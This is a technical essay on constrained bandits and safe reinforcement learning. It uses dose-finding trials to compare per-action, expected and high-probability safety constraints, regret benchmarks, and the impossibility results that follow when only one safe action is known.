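# High-probability and expected safety constraints in bandits and reinforcement learning with nonlinear rewards and costs

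## Learning to act when both reward and cost are unknown

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one action from a set and receives a random reward. The learner does not know the reward distributions and sees only the reward of the action it picked, so it must split its rounds between actions that look good (exploitation) and actions it knows too little about (exploration). Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who worried that it was cruel for medical trials to keep assigning treatments blindly as evidence came in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied human learning by having people pull one of two levers on a machine similar to a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

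In a constrained bandit, each action produces an unknown cost as well as an unknown reward, and the learner must keep the cost under a limit while still learning the costs. This makes exploration harder, because trying an action to learn its cost may break the limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the examples of a recommendation system whose suggestions attract clicks but drive customers away, and a drug that relieves a symptom but has too many side effects.

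### A trial that picks doses

The drug example has all the parts of the general problem. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) gives a version in which patients arrive one at a time. The trial records each patient's characteristics (the context z), assigns a dose (the action x), and then observes a reward (how much the patient benefited) and a cost (1 if the patient had an adverse event, 0 if not).

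The mean reward r(z, x) and mean cost c(z, x) are averages over many patients with the same characteristics on the same dose. Since the cost here is 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of an adverse event. The difference between one patient's reward or cost and its mean is noise. A patient with a 20 percent risk has a recorded cost of 0 or 1, never 0.2, so a single observation reveals little about the mean.

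The learner knows the cost limit τ. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, report that trials often set the acceptable chance of a severe side effect between 20 and 35 percent, and occasionally as high as 40. We use τ = 0.30. The limit applies to the mean cost, so a patient on a permitted dose can still have a severe side effect.

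A policy assigns each context a probability distribution over actions. It may always choose the same dose for a given kind of patient, or it may randomise. When it randomises, a per-action constraint applies τ to every dose the policy might draw, while an expected constraint applies τ only to the average over the draw.

Investigators must also choose the first patient's dose before any data exist. The usual theoretical assumption is a safe action x0 whose mean cost c0 is below τ and known before learning starts. The slack τ − c0 is the safety gap, which is 0.20 when c0 = 0.10 and τ = 0.30. Pacchiano and colleagues also assume that the safe action's mean reward r0 is known, while Hu and colleagues do not. Trials rely on a weaker assumption, because the safety of the starting dose is an educated guess. According to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, the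 first patients in the most common design get a dose that investigators consider safe from animal data or from experience with other diseases.

The learner's score is its regret, the total mean reward it loses relative to the best policy that obeys the same constraint:

Regret(T) = Σ [ r(z_t, π*) − r(z_t, π_t) ], summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

Here π_t is the learner's policy in round t, π* is the best feasible policy, and r(z, π) is the mean reward averaged over the policy's draw. The benchmark π* is chosen using the true reward and cost functions, but it must satisfy the safety constraint. If a dose helps 70 percent of patients but harms half of them, the learner incurs no regret for avoiding it. Suppose the best permitted dose helps 40 percent of patients and the safe dose helps 20 percent. A learner that always chooses the safe dose gives up 0.20 in expected reward per patient, or 200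 over a thousand patients, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. For ordinary bandits with 0-or-1 rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári give the best achievable worst-case regret as on the order of √T, and most research on constrained bandits aims for the same rate.

### Confidence sets

Everything the learner does about safety rests on knowing how wrong its estimates might be. Suppose an earlier study gave one dose to n patients and 20 percent of them had a serious side effect. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a width

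w = √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

such that the true mean exceeds the estimate by more than w with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05:

| Patients n | Estimated risk | Width w | Estimate plus width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.445 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.322 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.261 |

The width shrinks as one over the square root of n, so four times the data halves it. The same rate holds beyond this example, and *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) uses it in a single regret proof that covers a whole family of algorithms.

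With a limit of 0.30, a cautious learner can conclude that the dose is safe only in the last row, even though the estimate is well under the limit in every row. Reaching that conclusion takes 150 patients for one dose. Early-phase trials typically enrol few patients, so a learner that learns about each dose separately will run out of patients before it can resolve its uncertainty about which doses are safe.

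The requirement is stricter than the table suggests, because a learner uses many such bounds and needs all of them to hold at once. The simple remedy is to divide δ among them. With five doses and 100 rounds there are 500 bounds, each with an error probability of 0.0001, and the widths grow by a factor of about 1.75. The increase is modest because the widths depend on δ only through a logarithm.

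The simplest confidence set is an interval around one estimate. More generally, the learner starts with a function class, a set of functions that it assumes contains the true mean cost function, and keeps those consistent with the data. The true function stays in this confidence set with high probability if it is in the class. Otherwise, the guarantee does not hold, no matter how much data the learner collects.

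### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

For each action, most algorithms in this field compute a pessimistic cost and an optimistic reward. The pessimistic cost is the largest mean cost that any function in the cost confidence set assigns to the action, and the optimistic reward is the largest mean reward that any function in the reward confidence set assigns to it. The algorithms discard every action whose pessimistic cost exceeds τ, then play the remaining action with the highest optimistic reward.

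If the true cost function is in the confidence set, the pessimistic cost of an action is at least its true mean cost, so any action that passes the pessimistic test has a true mean cost within the limit. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), an early treatment of the problem, calls this half of the rule caution in the face of constraint violation.

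Optimism about reward does a different job. An action can look attractive because it is good or because the learner has hardly tried it. Playing it pays off in the first case and supplies data in the second, after which its optimistic reward falls. Here is one decision in the dosing trial, with the widths from above and a safe dose A whose means are known:

| Dose | Patients so far | Estimated cost | Pessimistic cost | Estimated reward | Optimistic reward |
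|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 100 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| C | 400 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| D | 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The learner rules out D and picks B, even though C has the higher estimated reward. If B's estimated reward stays at 0.36, its optimistic value drops below C's after about fifty more patients, and the learner switches to C. Dose D's estimated cost is well under 0.30 and it may well be the best permitted dose, but the learner cannot yet show that. In an ordinary bandit, optimism ensures that the best action always remains under consideration. Pessimism about cost removes that guarantee, and much of the theory is about restoring it, for example by adding a bonus to the optimistic reward.

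*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same two steps to dose-finding. It uses a confidence bound on toxicity to determine which doses are admissible, then chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of efficacy. Some designs use random draws instead of confidence bounds. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines two Thompson samplers, one for efficacy and one for safety. A Thompson sampler draws a model at random from the current posterior distribution and acts as if that model were true.

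### Linear and nonlinear models

Avoiding the need for 150 patients per dose requires a model that lets us use data on one action to learn about others. In the linear model, each action has a feature vector x of d numbers. The action's mean cost is the inner product ⟨x, μ*⟩, which is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its own unknown weight. The mean reward is ⟨x, θ*⟩, where θ* is a different unknown vector. In a contextual problem, the features describe the patient and dose together.

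*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) gives a medical interpretation. Patient features such as laboratory results determine toxicity through the weights μ*, and the dose scales that toxicity. For example, suppose the features are (1, k), where k is 0 for healthy kidneys and 1 for impaired ones, and the weights are (0.2, 0.3). A full dose then carries a risk of 0.20 for a healthy patient and 0.50 for an impaired one. Halving the dose lowers the impaired patient's risk to 0.25, which is under the limit.

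The learner estimates the weights by regularised least squares, a standard regression method. Its confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate μ̂, and the pessimistic cost has a closed form:

⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β √( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x ), where Σ = λI + the sum of x_s x_sᵀ over past actions x_s.

The factor β grows very slowly with time, and λ is a small constant the designer picks. Pacchiano and colleagues tighten the formula by using the known cost of the safe action, so the learner does not have to estimate that part.

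The square root measures how well past actions cover the direction of x. Suppose λ = 1 and 100 patients with healthy kidneys have taken the full dose. For another such patient, the width is β/√101, or about 0.1β, which reflects the familiar decay with sample size. For a patient with impaired kidneys, it is about β, ten times as wide, because the data contain no information about the second weight. A linear model therefore shares information only along directions that the learner has tried. Halving x also halves the width, which lets the learner move gradually outwards from a safe action when the set of actions is star-convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment from x0 to each of its members.

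The risk of side effects cannot keep rising linearly with dose, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Wheeler and colleagues list the curves that trial statisticians use instead, mostly S-shaped logistic functions with one or two unknown parameters. Shen and colleagues model the risk of dose k as q_k raised to the power a, where each q_k is a known number between 0 and 1 and a is the only unknown. Suppose q is 0.2 for a middle dose and 0.4 for a high one. If 10 percent of patients on the middle dose have side effects, then a is about 1.43, and the model predicts a 27 percent risk on the high dose, even though no patient has taken it.

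So a nonlinear model can also share a great deal of information, though the model may not be trustworthy. Wheeler and colleagues note that a one-parameter curve leads to faster dose escalation and a higher risk of side effects for participants, while a two-parameter curve probably captures the shape better but may take longer to reach the right dose.

Beyond such small families, the function class may contain anything from weighted sums of fixed curves to neural networks. The confidence set can be built the same way. Hu and colleagues keep every cost function c in the class for which Σ (c(z_i, x_i) − ĉ(z_i, x_i))², summed over past rounds, is below a known budget, where ĉ is the current regression fit. But the set is no longer an ellipsoid, its width has no general formula, and finding the pessimistic cost means solving an optimisation problem over functions. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee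 (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, consider confidence bounds for general functions so hard to maintain that their algorithms avoid them and use the prediction error of a regression method instead.

In all these models, one patient's dose does not affect the next patient. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The learner moves through states that depend on its earlier actions, so it must plan ahead. For example, when one patient takes a dose every week, each dose changes the condition that the next dose has to treat.

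### A limit in every round

Other constrained bandits limit cumulative quantities. In a knapsack bandit, each action uses part of a fixed budget, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can before the budget runs out. In a conservative bandit, the learner is compared with a baseline policy, such as the one a company already uses. Deb and colleagues require the learner's cumulative loss at every round to be at most 1 + α times that of the baseline, for a chosen α > 0. In both settings, using less of the budget or incurring less loss relative to the baseline in earlier rounds lets the learner use or lose more later.

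That trade is hard to defend when it involves patients. With a limit of 30 percent on the average risk in a trial of 100 people, a learner could expose 30 of them to a 60 percent risk and the other 70 to a 10 percent risk, since the average would be 25 percent. Shen and colleagues' design controls average toxicity in this way, and it begins by giving every dose once, including the highest. But they show that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant no matter how long the trial runs.

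A stage-wise constraint applies in every round, so safe rounds cannot make up for unsafe ones. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) distinguishes "hard" methods, which enforce the limit in every round, from "soft" methods, which tolerate some violations. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) cites a soft method for linear bandits whose regret over T rounds grows as a power of log T, but whose constraint violation grows as √T. Soft methods can start without a known safe action, but because hard methods must meet the limit from the first round, they need a safe action or some other guarantee that holds before any data arrive.

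## What "with high probability" and "in expectation" each promise

A stage-wise constraint keeps some quantity under τ in every round, but papers differ on which quantity. It can be the cost a patient actually suffers, the mean cost of the dose the patient receives, or an average over several doses the learner might have drawn. Papers use the phrases "with high probability" and "in expectation" to mark these differences, but they use neither phrase consistently.

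### Three sources of chance

In each round, the learner computes a policy π_t from its past data, sees the context z_t, draws an action x_t from the policy, and observes a cost C_t. This sequence has three sources of randomness.

Noise, the difference between the observed cost C_t and its mean c(z_t, x_t), would remain even if the learner knew the mean exactly.

Estimation error arises because the past data are a random sample. If the first twenty patients on a harmful dose happen to tolerate it well, the learner will underestimate the dose's risk.

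The learner's draw of an action adds randomness whenever the policy gives positive probability to more than one action. The learner knows these probabilities and could set any of them to zero, so this is the only source of randomness it directly controls.

### The two constraints as formulas

The per-action constraint is

P( c(z_t, x_t) ≤ τ for every t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The expected constraint is

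P( Σ_x π_t(x | z_t) c(z_t, x) ≤ τ for every t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both formulas use the mean cost c, so both average over the noise, and both have an outer probability that covers estimation error. They differ only in that the expected constraint also averages over the learner's draw.

Pacchiano and colleagues write the expected constraint as an inequality with no probability attached. But they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm accepts as feasible is feasible, in all rounds simultaneously. A learner that relies on estimates can hardly guarantee more, since any finite sample may be misleading.

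Under the per-action constraint, δ is an upper bound on the probability that any patient in a trial receives a dose whose mean cost exceeds τ, not the share of patients who may receive one. If the same trial were run 100 times with δ = 0.05, no patient would receive such a dose in about 95 or more of the runs. In the rest, the confidence set may have missed the true cost function, and the guarantee does not limit how many patients receive such a dose.

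If a policy always picks the same action, the two constraints are equivalent. If it randomises, the stricter constraint implies the weaker one, because when every action it might pick has mean cost at most τ, the average is also at most τ. The weaker constraint doesn't imply the stricter one, because a policy can mix an action whose mean cost is above τ with one whose mean cost is below τ and still keep the average at most τ.

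### How the words mislead

Hu and colleagues promise "with high probability, feasibility at every round". They apply feasibility to the distribution that the learner chooses before sampling, and they state that an individual sampled action or realised cost can exceed τ. Their "high probability" refers to the chance that the estimates are good enough, which is also present in the expected constraint. Readers of Pacchiano and colleagues will probably take the promise to cover every action, because that paper calls the per-action constraint the high-probability setting.

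"Zero violation" can mislead in the same way. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm uses is safe. A policy is safe if its expected utility is at or above a floor, which is equivalent to keeping an expected cost at or below a ceiling. In the bandit version of their problem, a policy can therefore regularly draw an action whose utility is below the floor and still count as having zero violations.

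The meaning of "in expectation" has also shifted. In a 2025 workshop abstract, Dragazis and Pacchiano describe earlier algorithms as keeping the expected cost below a threshold with high probability, where the expectation averages over noise. Pacchiano and colleagues contrast this same kind of constraint with constraints "in expectation".

| Work | Phrase | Quantity that must respect the limit |
|---|---|---|
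| Pacchiano and colleagues | "high probability" | Mean cost of the action played |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | "in expectation" | Mean cost averaged over the learner's draw |
| Hu and colleagues | feasible "with high probability" | Mean cost averaged over the learner's draw |
| Kitamura and colleagues | "zero-violation" | Mean utility averaged over the learner's draw |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano, on earlier work | "in expectation" | Mean cost of each action |
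| Dragazis and Pacchiano, on their own method | "high-probability" | The cost actually observed |

### From the strictest promise to the weakest

The strictest promise covers every cost that actually occurs, with certainty. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget at all times with probability one. Their motivating example is a car, which stops when its tank is empty even if its expected fuel use is within the tank's capacity. They prove that policies that are optimal under expectation constraints, or under constraints that allow a small chance of failure, can exceed the budget by an arbitrarily large amount.

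In a drug trial, certainty would rule out any dose that carries any risk. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore ask for P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in each round. Here δ is the tolerated chance that noise pushes one patient's cost over the limit. They use a separate δ′ for the chance that the estimates are wrong. More data cannot reduce the noise, but a lower dose can, because in their model the dose scales both the mean cost and its variability. They guarantee the constraint with the condition

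g · ( m + κ √(2 log(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ,

where g is the dose's known effect on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the patient's mean cost at full dose, and κ bounds the spread of the noise.

Suppose the cost is a continuous toxicity score with m = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3. A limit on the mean allows doses up to g = 0.6. At that dose the mean equals the limit, so if the noise is symmetric, about half of all patients will exceed it. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 2.45, and the high-probability condition allows doses only up to g = 0.30.

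That is stricter than necessary when the noise distribution is known. For normal noise with standard deviation 0.2, a dose with g = 0.36 would keep 95 percent of costs under the limit. But the guarantee applies to each round separately, so 1,000 rounds could include about 50 costs over the limit. Keeping all 1,000 under it with 95 percent probability would require a δ of about 0.00005 per round, which lowers g to about 0.22.

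Dragazis and Pacchiano measured how often observed costs exceeded the limit τ in experiments with ten values of τ. With their method, the rate was 0.02 percent at every value. With a baseline that limited only the expected cost, it ranged from 13 percent at the loosest limit to 24 percent at the tightest. These violations were consistent with the baseline's guarantee, which did not cover individual outcomes.

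The next two promises are the per-action constraint and the expected constraint in the current context. Limits on averages over contexts, rounds or episodes are weaker still. Hu and colleagues avoid averaging over contexts because a violation for one kind of patient could then be offset by slack for another. Their policy must meet the limit separately for each patient's characteristics, although it may still randomise its action for that patient.

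These promises differ widely when τ = 0.30 in the kidney example, where a full dose carries a 20 percent risk for a healthy patient and a 50 percent risk for an impaired one.

| Promise | Most that a patient with impaired kidneys can receive |
|---|---|
| Every observed cost under τ, with certainty | No drug |
| Observed cost under τ with probability 0.95 | 10 percent of a full dose |
| Mean cost of each action at most τ | 60 percent of a full dose |
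| Mean cost of the policy for this patient at most τ | A full dose with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing |
| Average over all patients at most τ, when three in four are healthy | A full dose every time |

Under the expected constraint, this patient's risk is 30 percent before the draw and either 50 percent or zero after it. The last row is possible because the average risk across patients is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 27.5 percent.

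### When "probably under the limit" allows a high mean

In the kidney table, requiring the observed cost to be under τ with probability 0.95 is much stricter than limiting the mean cost. This depends on the cost being either 0 or 1. An observed cost under 0.30 must then be 0, so the requirement caps the risk at 5 percent and the value of τ hardly matters.

With other costs the order can reverse. Suppose the cost is the number of days in hospital and the limit τ is two. A dose sends 96 patients in 100 home after one day, but the other four stay for 60 days. The observed cost is under the limit with probability 0.96, so the dose passes a 0.95 requirement, which depends only on how often the cost exceeds τ, not on the size of the excess. But the mean cost is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 60 = 3.36 days, well over the limit.

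When costs lie between 0 and 1, rare large costs can raise the mean by less. If P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, the mean is at most (1 − δ)τ + δ. With τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that bound is 0.24, and a cost that equals 0.2 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise reaches it. Dragazis and Pacchiano's condition rules this case out because it adds a safety margin to the mean, which keeps the mean itself under τ. A probability requirement alone does not keep the mean under τ, so it belongs above the per-action constraint in the ordering only when something else limits the size of the rare large costs.

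A limit on an expectation can be stronger than a limit on a probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 0.05. The converse is false, because a system with a 5 percent chance of spending 100 steps in unsafe states has an expected count of 5. The expectation here is of a count of bad events, so it depends on how many occur.

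### Two arms and two different targets

Pacchiano and colleagues introduce the expected constraint because, in their view, per-action constraints often lead to overly conservative strategies. The simplest case has two actions, or arms, and a limit of τ = 0.2:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 0 | 0 |
| Second arm | 1 | 0.8 |

Suppose someone already knows all four numbers. Under the per-action constraint, the second arm is not allowed and the best achievable reward is 0. Under the expected constraint, a policy may play the second arm with probability p as long as 0.8p ≤ 0.2. The best choice is p = 0.25, which gives a mean reward of 0.25 per round.

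Over 1,000 rounds, this policy plays the second arm about 250 times. If each round treats one patient and the cost is the probability of an adverse event, about 200 of those 250 patients will have one. The average risk over all 1,000 patients is exactly the permitted 20 percent, but each of the 250 faces four times the permitted risk.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, use a similar pair of arms to criticise an earlier version of Pacchiano and colleagues' work. They call the best policy under the expected constraint "only safe in aggregate", and compare it to alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses. They also point out that a budget on total cost over the run has much the same effect, because the best plan in their example plays the harmful arm until the budget runs out and then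 switches, which exposes about the same number of patients.

Chen and colleagues propose penalizing the learner in each round by its reward shortfall or its excess cost, whichever is larger. In the two-arm example, each pull of the second arm incurs a penalty of 0.6, however much reward it brings. Their algorithms, which begin by trying every arm once, do not guarantee safety in any particular round, but the expected number of unsafe pulls grows only logarithmically with T. A learner that satisfies the expected constraint perfectly and earns the best possible reward makes 250,000 such pulls in a million rounds. So a learner that meets the expected constraint in every round can expose more people to an over-limit action than one that occasionally breaks a stricter constraint.

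Randomising helps only under the expected constraint. When every action in a mixture must be within the limit, the mixture's reward is an average of permitted rewards, so the best of those actions does at least as well alone. McMahan and Zhu prove a similar result for their budget, showing that any randomised policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that costs no more and earns at least as much. Under the expected constraint, a policy can earn more than the best within-limit action only by giving positive probability to an action over the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with one constraint and a finite set of arms, the policy their algorithm computes never needs to mix more than two arms. With m constraints, it needs at most m + 1.

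The relaxation does not increase the achievable reward if the learner can average the actions themselves. Suppose the second arm is a full dose of a drug, and both reward and cost are proportional to the dose. Giving everyone a quarter dose produces a reward of 0.25 at a cost of 0.2, and no action exceeds the limit. The two targets differ when no such intermediate action exists, or when its reward and cost do not lie on the straight line between those of the two arms.

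### Why regrets under the two constraints are not comparable

Changing the constraint also changes the benchmark that defines zero regret. In the two-arm example, a learner that always plays the safe arm has zero regret under the per-action constraint, but a regret of 250 over 1,000 rounds under the expected constraint. The policy that plays the second arm a quarter of the time has zero regret under the expected constraint. Its regret against the per-action benchmark would be −250 over the same 1,000 rounds, but only because it plays an arm that the per-action constraint forbids.

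Regret bounds can match despite this difference. For linear models, Pacchiano and colleagues prove bounds of the same order under both constraints. Apart from logarithmic factors, each grows as d√T, multiplied by a term that depends on the safe action. These rates describe how quickly each learner approaches its own target, but not how far apart the targets are. A gap of 0.25 per round between the targets adds up to 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, while √T is only 100.

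The same thing happens with limits on observed costs. Dragazis and Pacchiano note that their regret bound does not depend on δ, because the benchmark must satisfy the same limit as the learner. A smaller δ forces both to use lower doses, so patients benefit less even though the regret bound stays the same. Measuring how much reward is lost under a stricter constraint requires comparing the benchmarks' rewards. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually lead to lower reward than constraints on averages.

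The choice of constraint also affects what the learner can find out. Suppose it knows the safe arm, but knows only that the second arm's mean cost is at most 1. Under the expected constraint with τ = 0.2, it can play the second arm with probability 0.2 from the first round, since the average cost would be at most 0.2. Under the per-action constraint, it needs evidence that the second arm is safe before playing it even once.

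## Why one known safe action is not enough

Suppose two arms are unrelated, so playing one gives no information about the other. The per-action constraint requires evidence that the second arm is safe before its first play, but only playing that arm can provide this evidence, even if the first arm is known to be safe.

### Two worlds with the same data

Take a cost limit of τ = 0.5 and two possible worlds that differ only in the second arm's mean cost:

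| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost, good world | Mean cost, bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second arm | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The learner knows everything in the table except which world it is in, so it must satisfy the per-action constraint in both.

Let p be the probability that the learner plays the second arm at least once in T rounds. This probability is the same in both worlds because, until the learner first plays the second arm, all its observations come from the safe arm, which behaves identically in both. For each round, the probability that the first play of the second arm comes in that round is therefore the same in both worlds, and p is the sum of these probabilities over the T rounds.

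In the bad world, a single play of the second arm breaks the constraint, so p can be at most δ. The learner therefore plays the second arm with probability at most δ in the good world too. Otherwise it plays the safe arm in every round and loses a reward of 1 each time, so

expected regret in the good world ≥ (1 − δ)T.

With δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the learner loses at least 950 of a possible 1,000.

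No learner can improve on this bound by using the data better, and a learner that ignores the data can attain it. Before the first round, this learner tosses a biased coin, then plays the second arm forever with probability δ and the safe arm forever otherwise. It satisfies the constraint in both worlds, and its expected regret in the good world is exactly (1 − δ)T. The bound doesn't depend on how dangerous the bad world is. The proof would be the same if the second arm's cost there were 0.51 instead of 0.9.

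Pacchiano and colleagues conclude in their Remark 7 that the high-probability problem cannot be solved for multi-armed bandits. They argue informally that pulling the safe arm provides no information about the cost of the others. "Solved" here has to mean achieving low regret, since a learner that always plays the safe arm satisfies the constraint. Chen and colleagues similarly note that an earlier per-action method does not extend to separate arms, because it relies on a continuous range of actions with a linear cost.

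### What the argument assumes

The proof requires the safe arm to behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose instead that its mean cost is 0.05 in the good world and 0.15 in the bad one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a learner can tell the worlds apart with 95 percent confidence after about 600 plays of the safe arm. If it correctly identifies the good world, it can then switch to the second arm, and its regret stays at about 600 no matter how long the run lasts.

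*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) applies this idea to any finite set of actions. It assumes that any two candidate cost functions differ by at least a fixed amount on some action already known to be safe. The learner plays the safe action on which the remaining candidates differ most, until only one candidate is left.

Actions can also be related as doses of the same drug. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021), each drug has an adjustable dose, and the learner may use only doses it has verified as safe. The lower bound on the number of trials includes a term for finding where each drug's doses become unsafe. Besides knowing that risk rises with dose, the learner needs some limit on how fast it can rise, because a low risk at a small dose does not otherwise limit the risk at a larger one.

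The result holds only if the learner can't rule out the bad world. If earlier experiments had established that the second arm's mean cost was at most 0.5, the learner could play it from the first round. The result doesn't depend on uncertainty about rewards, since the second arm's reward is 1 in both worlds. In Sridharan and Yoo's setting, the learner even finds out after each round how well every action would have performed, but it still can't learn safely if the costs of safe actions reveal too little about the costs of the others.

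With many untried arms, the proof needs a single environment in which all the high-reward ones are unsafe. For example, suppose there are 100 untried arms, each with a reward of 1, and the learner knows that exactly one is over the limit. It can pick one at random and play it forever. This satisfies the per-action constraint with δ = 0.01, and the learner has no regret if its arm is safe. The constraint allows this strategy because δ covers any source of error, including an unlucky random choice by the learner.

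A learner that is allowed a few violations can test the second arm. Chen and colleagues' learner keeps an arm available as long as the lowest plausible value of its cost is within the limit, so it tries the second arm and abandons it only when the data show that it is unsafe. In the bad world, the main term of their bound comes to about 19 plays of the second arm in 1,000 rounds and 38 in a million. In a drug trial, each of those plays would expose a patient to a 90 percent risk. Sridharan and Yoo likewise find that much of the difficulty disappears when only the total violation over the run has to stay small.

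The proof also depends on the limit applying separately in each round. If the limit were instead on the total mean cost, at most 0.5t after t rounds, one play of the safe arm would leave an allowance of 1 for round 2, enough to play the second arm even in the bad world. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) uses a similar approach for a constraint on cumulative reward, where the learner plays a default arm until it has enough slack to run an ordinary bandit algorithm. This wait adds only a fixed term to the regret bound. The expected constraint also removes the obstacle, because it lets the learner randomise from the first round.

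### Why the safe action must be known before round one

Without a known safe arm, the learner may break the constraint in its first round. Suppose there are ten arms and only one is safe, but the learner doesn't know which. Its probabilities for the first choice add up to 1, so it gives at least one arm a probability of 0.1 or less. If that arm is the safe one, the learner breaks the constraint in the first round with probability at least 0.9. Better statistical methods cannot prevent this, because the learner has no data yet.

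For this reason, Pacchiano and colleagues call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary". They also require the action to be available in every round. In reinforcement learning, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding assumption that a safe action is known in every state, in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. This assumption is not enough when some states are unsafe, because a harmless action may lead to a state from which the learner cannot continue safely. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, therefore assume a known set of states and actions within which the learner can safely complete an entire episode.

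The learner does not need to know the safe action's exact cost or reward, because it can estimate both by playing the action repeatedly. This can take a long time when the safety gap is small. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that the number of plays needed to estimate the gap is between

16 log K / (τ − c0)² and 64 log K / (τ − c0)²,

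where K is the number of episodes. With a gap of 0.20 and 100,000 episodes, that is between about 4,600 and 18,400 plays. Halving the gap multiplies both numbers by four.

If the gap is zero, a safe action may be useless for learning. Sridharan and Yoo give an example with a linear cost, a limit of zero, and a safe action whose features are all zero. Every linear function assigns that action a cost of zero, so the learner learns nothing about the weights by playing it. It can never show that any other action is safe, even though linear functions are normally easy to learn. With a positive gap and a known bound on the size of the weights, all sufficiently small actions are safe from the start. The learner can then explore in every direction if such actions are available.

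### Two actions in a linear model

Even with a linear cost model, observing one action's cost may not provide information about another's. A linear model can represent any set of unrelated actions by giving each action its own feature, which makes each action's cost a separate unknown weight.

Amani and colleagues use a two-action example of this kind to argue for a condition on the action set. The known safe action has features (1, 0) and the other has features (0, 1). The true cost weights are (0, 1), so the first action costs 0 and the second costs 1. Both costs are below the limit τ = 2, so the second action is also safe, and it has the higher reward. They argue that the learner will still keep playing the first action, because it has no safe way to explore the second.

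The paper's assumptions contradict this. They bound the length of the weight vector by √d, which is about 1.41 for two features. The second action's cost equals the second weight, so it cannot exceed 1.41, which is below the limit of 2. The paper also assumes that all mean costs lie between 0 and 1. A learner that used either assumption could safely play the second action in the first round.

The paper's algorithm may still get stuck on the first action, because its confidence set is wider than these assumptions require. With λ = 1, noise of scale 1, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the pessimistic cost of the second action is at least 6. Playing the first action never reduces this cost, since it provides no data about the second weight. The original example therefore shows a limitation of this algorithm, not an impossibility for every learner.

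Setting τ = 0.5 and letting the second weight be either 0.1 or 0.9 repairs the example. These values satisfy both the bound of 1.41 on the weights and the assumption that costs cannot exceed 1. A limit of 1.2 would be enough if the learner knew only the bound on the weights, but not if it also knew the bound on costs. The rewards are already 0 and 1, so the result is exactly the two-world problem, and any learner that satisfies the constraint has a regret of at least (1 − δ)T in the good world.

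Amani and colleagues present two reinforcement-learning algorithms. One constrains an average over the learner's draw. The other applies the limit to every action, and it avoids the impossibility by assuming a star-convex set of features. The end of Remark 7 in Pacchiano and colleagues is therefore too broad in claiming that reinforcement-learning extensions such as this one constrain only an expectation and cannot work under the high-probability constraint.

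### What data from safe actions must reveal

Sridharan and Yoo give a general version of the two-world argument. Suppose the learner knows the exact costs of a set of safe actions, and for every action outside the set, some candidate cost function matches those costs but puts the outside action over the limit. The learner then cannot guarantee that any action outside the set is safe. If the best safe action earns at least c more per round than the best action in the set, a learner that plays only actions it can guarantee are safe has a regret of at least cT. In the two-world example, the set contains only the safe arm, and c = 1.

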